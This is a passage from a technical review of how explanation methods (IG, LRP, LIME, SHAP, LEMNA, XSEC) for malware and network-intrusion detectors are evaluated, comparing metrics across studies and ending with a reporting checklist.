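| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.005 |
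| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | No | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | No | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | No | 0.289 | 180 |

They then graded each method on each criterion. The best method and any with similar results are "strong", the worst and any equally bad are "weak", and the rest are "medium". They recommend IG or LRP for anyone who has the network's weights, and LIME or a white-box explanation of a surrogate network for everyone else.

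These grades are relative, so they depend on which methods the study compared. Adding a seventh method slower than LEMNA could have raised LEMNA's speed grade from weak to medium. Warnecke and colleagues also don't say how close two results must be to count as similar.

The paper's claim that white-box methods rank better on every criterion is also too strong. LIME has a lower mean removal area than Gradients and a shorter listed run time than IG, and all six methods are equally weak on robustness. The text gives the run time of IG and LRP as under 50 milliseconds, but IG's average is 300 milliseconds. LRP's listed 0.05 seconds appears to be the sum over the four systems instead of the mean, which would be about 0.013 seconds. If so, LRP is about 24 times as fast as IG, not six times. None of these corrections changes the recommendation.

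Averaging over four such different systems causes larger problems. LEMNA's mean of 180 seconds comes almost entirely from DAMD. On the other three systems it averages 4.4 seconds, slightly less than SHAP. DAMD also accounts for most of LRP's lead over LIME in the removal test, where the gap between their mean areas falls from 0.128 to 0.032 when DAMD is excluded. Gradients beats LIME on three of the four systems and loses on the average only because it does so badly on VulDeePecker.

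Someone with a PDF detector should therefore read the Mimicus+ results and ignore the means. IG, LRP and Gradients are nearly tied on Mimicus+ in both conciseness and sparsity, so the fastest of them is sufficient. Someone who has to explain a detector like DAMD without its weights shouldn't follow the advice to use LIME, since its removal area on DAMD is 0.919 and only 4% of its top features recur between runs. No black-box method in the study explained DAMD well enough.

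Warnecke and colleagues say that the importance of each criterion depends on the task, but they also call IG and LRP the best overall, which implies a weighting they don't state. Suppose an app store wants to explain 100,000 verdicts a day from a detector like Drebin+. At the 2020 speeds, IG would need about three hours and LRP 14 minutes. Whether IG's slightly better removal area (0.446 against 0.474) is worth the extra time depends on what the store does with the explanations. The criteria also overlap. A black-box method that samples too few perturbations does worse on both completeness and stability, so the summary may count one fault twice.

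### Two studies of network intrusion

Arreche, Guntur and Roberts (2024) applied all six criteria to SHAP and LIME in *E-XAI*, using three datasets of network traffic and seven kinds of classifier, including neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. In a poster about the project, Arreche, Guntur and colleagues conclude that explanation methods need to improve on all six criteria before anyone uses them in production.

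*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* is the 2025 follow-up. It tests IG, LRP and DeepLift with a neural network on the same three datasets and compares the results with those of E-XAI. White-box methods matched or beat black-box methods on every criterion except stability.

The conciseness ranking depended on the dataset. On NSL-KDD, the white-box methods beat LIME on all classifiers and beat SHAP on all but two. On CICIDS-2017, SHAP ranked first when it explained a support vector machine, and IG ranked second. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, IG tied for first with SHAP on two neural networks. Many of these comparisons change both the classifier and the explanation method, so if SHAP on a support vector machine beats IG on a neural network, the reason may be that the support vector machine depends on fewer features.

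The result for stability is the reverse of the 2020 finding because of how the study measures it. For a single connection, all three white-box methods scored 1.00, as they should. The study also built "global" explanations, which add up each feature's relevance over many connections, and compared them over three runs. On CICIDS-2017, the runs shared 65% of the top 20 features for LRP, 60% for DeepLift and 55% for IG. The study attributes such differences to chance in a collection of samples. If so, the score reflects the sampling of the traffic more than the explanation method.

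The study's version of the removal test differs even more from the original. It drops the top features in the global list from the dataset, trains a new network on what is left and measures that network's accuracy. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the study dropped the features that LRP and IG ranked highest. This is a retraining test like Remove and Retrain, so it tests the data and not the original network. A global list can also miss features that matter, because a feature's relevances of +0.8 for one connection and −0.8 for another add up to zero.

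The study concludes that white-box methods are preferable but that none of the three methods is ready for production, mainly because of delays and the risk of manipulated explanations. That caution is justified, but the study's ranking of the methods is based on its own definitions and shouldn't count as a replication of the 2020 results.

### A network that explains itself

XSEC, which Shreekumar and colleagues presented in August 2026, builds the explanation into the classifier. During training it learns a set of prototypes, typical patterns for each class, and a mask for each prototype that selects some of the input features. To classify a sample, the network applies every mask, converts each selection into an internal code and measures how similar that code is to the prototype. A final layer turns the similarities into class scores. The explanation adds up the masks of the best-matching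 prototypes of the predicted class:

$$w = \sum_{i \in I} s_i\, m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the mask of prototype $i$, $s_i$ is its similarity to the sample, and $I$ is the set of best matches. If one mask selects features 1 and 2 with a similarity of 3, and another selects features 2 and 3 with a similarity of 2, the relevances of features 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 2.

The masks stay fixed after training. Each explanation uses the three best matches from ten prototypes per class, so each class has only 120 possible combinations of masks. XSEC's perfect stability score is therefore partly a result of its design. Comparing explanations of different samples would show how much they adapt to the input.

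Shreekumar and colleagues compared XSEC with nine other methods on five datasets, covering PDF malware, phishing websites, Windows malware and two kinds of network attack. They used LEMNA's three tests, randomising features instead of setting them to zero. In the synthetic test, which keeps the top features and randomises the rest, XSEC did best on PDF malware and both network datasets. In the augmentation test, it did best on one network dataset. In the deduction test, which is closest to the 2020 measure, Occlusion did best. Occlusion alters the input and records how the output changes, much like the brute-force baseline of 2019. XSEC consistently beat LIME, SHAP and Gradients.

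The comparison has a weakness that applies to all self-explaining networks. XSEC explains its own network, while IG or LIME explains an ordinary one, so a steeper fall in the deduction test may come from a network that is easier to disturb rather than from a better explanation. The ordinary network was also more accurate. On PDF malware, XSEC misclassified 1.05% of the files and the ordinary network 0.15%. On phishing websites, XSEC's false-alarm rate was 7.1% and the ordinary network's was 3.8%. A team that receives thousands of alerts may prefer the more accurate detector, even if its explanations are worse.

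Completeness is missing from the study, although the all-zero explanations from one reduced version of XSEC show that it would have been worth measuring.

### Transformers and language models

One of the ten methods was a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Transformers compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step, and many researchers read these weights as an explanation. Shreekumar and colleagues used the average weights as relevances. These were sparse (an area of 0.904 on phishing websites and 0.921 on Windows malware) and perfectly stable, so they would have looked like a good explanation on those two measures alone. But XSEC consistently beat them in the three fidelity tests.

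The three measures require a relevance vector, so they don't apply directly to explanations that language models write as text. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025), for example, compares ways of fine-tuning a model to explain malware verdicts in plain language. One of them, LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights, which cut the model size by up to 81% while keeping the explanations competitive. An evaluator could test such explanations by extracting the features that the text names, removing them from the input and checking whether the detector's score falls. This check matters because a language model can write a convincing account of malware without any information about which features the detector used.

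### The protocol-aware audit

In the most recent study, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the inputs that explanation methods and removal tests give to the neural network describe impossible traffic. For example, LIME may create a connection that has TCP flags set but doesn't use TCP, or one whose average packet is longer than its longest packet.

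They prove that if two detectors agree on every input that obeys the rules of network traffic, an explanation method that queries only such inputs gives the same explanation for both. If the method also queries impossible inputs, the explanations can differ, even though the detectors behave identically on all real traffic. The proof starts the method from the same input and random seed for each detector. The first query is then the same and returns the same output, so the second query is also the same, and so on to the end. The same reasoning applies to removal tests, whose altered inputs can also break the rules.

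El-Mahmoud and colleagues then built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, IG and DeepLIFT. Their LIME repairs each perturbation until it satisfies the rules, and their IG starts from a real training sample instead of all zeros. They tested these versions on four datasets and three kinds of classifier. To measure faithfulness, they replaced top-ranked features with their means and computed a correlation. A higher correlation indicates a more faithful explanation.

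| Method | Faithfulness on the neural network, standard | Faithfulness, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| IG | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, including all four with the neural network. Its stability also changed. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME selected the same top features every time, but the protocol-aware version had an average similarity of 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. Two lists of ten features with five in common have a Jaccard index of 5/15, or 0.33, but an overlap of 0.5 by the 2020 formula. On the 2020 scale, 0.575 would be roughly 0.72.

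The protocol-aware version both changes how LIME samples and repairs the results, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the difference. A lower score for the repaired version shows that an evaluation of LIME can depend on settings that many papers barely mention, but it doesn't prove that the standard explanations were better.

The audit reports six results for each method: faithfulness, stability, stability under attack, agreement with other methods, usefulness for selecting features, and computation required. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't combine these into one score because, for example, high agreement can't make up for low faithfulness. This is better than averaging, and their data supports it. The protocol-aware versions of IG and DeepLIFT agreed almost perfectly on one dataset (a rank correlation of 0.971), probably in part because both used the same reference samples.

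The audit leaves out completeness, which is a gap for this design because repairing a perturbed copy can undo the change LIME made. If that happens often, many copies will get the same score as the original, and LIME may return an explanation close to zero. Counting such explanations would show whether the repair causes this problem.

### Which scores can be compared

The later studies use the names of the 2020 measures, or similar ones, for quite different calculations.

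| Study | Removal test | Sparsity | Completeness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Remove each input's top features and average the original class's score | Area under the curve of mass around zero | Share of inputs for which 5% of perturbations change the label | Average overlap of top features between runs |
| *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* | Drop the globally top-ranked features, retrain and measure accuracy | Share of features below each threshold after min-max scaling | Share of inputs whose class changes when the top two features change | Share of top features common to all three runs |
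| *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* | None | Number of features with positive relevance | None | For SHAP, how much relevances vary within one type of attack |
| Shreekumar and colleagues | Randomise top features and count unchanged labels | Area, using absolute relevances | None | Overlap of the top ten between two runs |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Replace top features with their means and compute a correlation | A sparsity score and a normalised entropy | None | Jaccard index of top features between runs |

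Values from different rows are not comparable, even when they share a column heading. Within a study, two scores are comparable if they come from the same network, data, replacement value, number of removed features and scaling. Method names also need checking. The "DeepLift" in the 2025 study is the SHAP software package's version, which combines ideas from DeepLift and SHAP. The SHAP results in the protocol-aware audit were identical in every run, so they can't come from the random sampling that made SHAP unstable in 2020.

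Stability is the only measure that two of the studies calculate in nearly the same way. Warnecke et al. and Shreekumar et al. both compared lists of the top ten features on PDF malware data with 135 features. LIME scored 0.446 in the first study and 0.116 in the second, and SHAP scored 0.411 and 0.170. The formula is the same, so the difference must come from the networks, the data preparation or the settings of the explanation methods. Even comparable scores depend on the setup, so they can't be quoted as fixed properties of LIME or SHAP.

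The 2020 ranking has therefore held only in part. IG has remained among the better methods in most later tests. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) often ranks it above Gradients and a third white-box method, although Gradients sometimes wins when the program simplifies the graphs first. LRP also did well in the 2025 study, but XSEC's evaluation and the protocol-aware audit did not include it. LIME has done poorly in most comparisons. SHAP and LEMNA have moved the most in the rankings. SHAP went from last place in the 2020 removal test to first on the audit's neural network, and LEMNA went from the least sparse method to one of the sparsest. Anyone choosing between these two based on a published ranking should repeat the test on their own detector.

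### What good scores do not certify

All of these measures evaluate the explanation, not the detector. If a network relies on an artefact, a faithful explanation will highlight that artefact and may still be concise, sparse and available for every input.

Mimicus+ shows how much an analyst can learn from such an explanation. As expected, JavaScript tops IG's list for malicious verdicts, since it occurs in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the benign ones. The features behind benign verdicts are more worrying. Font counts above zero occur in 98.4% of the benign files and 20.8% of the malicious ones, and two properties of the document's title occur in 68.6% and 4.8%, respectively. The network has apparently learned to treat signs of a finished document as evidence that it is harmless, and an attacker could add fonts and a title to a malicious file without affecting what it does.

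Another of IG's top features for malicious verdicts is the average position of the pages, which is present in 100.0% of both classes and so can't help separate them as a yes/no feature. IG can still give it a high relevance, because IG compares the file with a baseline in which the feature is 0, a value that almost never occurred in the training data. The removal test also sets the feature to 0, so it may confirm the high relevance, but both results would then describe how the network reacts to an impossible file.

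In a similar case from XSEC's evaluation, the explanations for network intrusion single out the minimum "time to live", a counter that limits how many devices a packet can pass through. Most benign connections in the dataset have a value of 31, and the attacks often have higher ones. Shreekumar and colleagues note that this pattern is specific to the dataset. The value depends on the computers' configuration and the route between them, so the detector may have learned to recognise the test network instead of the attacks. The explanation is useful because it reveals this possibility, which a high fidelity score alone would not have shown.

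Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts in all four of their systems. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) addresses the same concern about hidden correlations in recent intrusion detectors, and reports that different explanation tools gave conflicting results for most of these detectors. To find artefacts, someone who knows the data has to ask whether each top feature would still indicate an attack on another network or in another year.

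Planting a feature in the training data gives the tester a known answer to check explanations against. The backdoor tests by He and colleagues do this by hiding a trigger in the data. A simpler version for PDF files adds a meaningless yes/no feature, sets it to 1 in 90% of the malicious training files and 10% of the benign ones, and trains a new network. The tester first switches the feature off in some test files to confirm that the network's score changes, then counts how often the explanation ranks the feature near the top. A second network, trained with the feature's values assigned at random, serves as the control, and a method that still ranks the feature near the top there is not describing the network.

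The planted feature shouldn't be too obvious. As part of its robustness test, the 2025 white-box study trained a model to depend on a single feature, and both IG and LRP ranked that feature first every time. Any reasonable method should pass such a test, so the test can't separate good methods from mediocre ones. Planting several features of different strengths is more informative.

### A reporting checklist

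A study that wants others to be able to use its scores should report the following:

1. The network, the dataset, the mix of classes and the error rate for each class.
2. The explanation software and its settings, including the baseline, the number of perturbations and how the program generates them.
3. Removal curves for each class, with the number of features removed, at least two replacement values and a random ranking.
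4. The median and range of the number of features above a stated threshold, and the exact scaling formula.
5. The number of inputs that the study tried to explain, and how many explanations were empty, noisy or too slow.
6. The overlap between runs with different seeds, the overlap expected by chance, and the overlap between different inputs.
7. The time per explanation, including perturbations and network runs, with the hardware and batch size.
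8. The result of a planted-feature test, and a list of top features that an expert considers artefacts.
9. The unscaled relevance vectors, so that others can compute their own measures.

Setting a minimum for each measure before looking at the results also helps. Suppose a team wants to explain VulDeePecker's predictions, has access to the model's weights, and is choosing between IG and LIME. The team sets the minimums below, and the results come from the 2020 paper. "Total relevance" is the sum of the scaled relevances in a 50-token snippet.

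| Check | Minimum standard | IG | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal area | Clearly below a random ranking | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Total relevance | At most 10 | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| Overlap between runs | At least 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.446 |
| Time per snippet | At most 1 second | 0.40 s | 0.03 s, plus 500 network runs |
| Snippets without a useful explanation | At most 1% | Not measured | 7.1% had too few label changes |

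The removal areas are practically equal, so they don't help in choosing between the methods. LIME fails on total relevance and overlap, and its label changes suggest that it may also fail on completeness. Under minimum standards, LIME's speed can't make up for more than half of its top ten tokens changing between runs, as it could in a weighted average. The team should therefore provisionally choose IG.

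The team still needs two results for IG. The first is a removal curve for a random ranking to compare with IG's, because He and colleagues found a VulDeePecker snippet on which random removal lowered the score more than IG did. The second is a run of IG on about 300 randomly chosen snippets. If none of the explanations is empty or uninformative, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If IG fails either check, neither method is good enough yet.

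Without the weights, the team couldn't use IG directly. It could run LIME with 5,000 perturbations instead of 500 and measure the overlap again. If the overlap is still below 0.8, the team could run LIME ten times per snippet and show only the tokens that rank in the top ten in at least eight runs. That shorter list would need its own removal test, because a token can rank in the top ten every time and still have little effect on the verdict.
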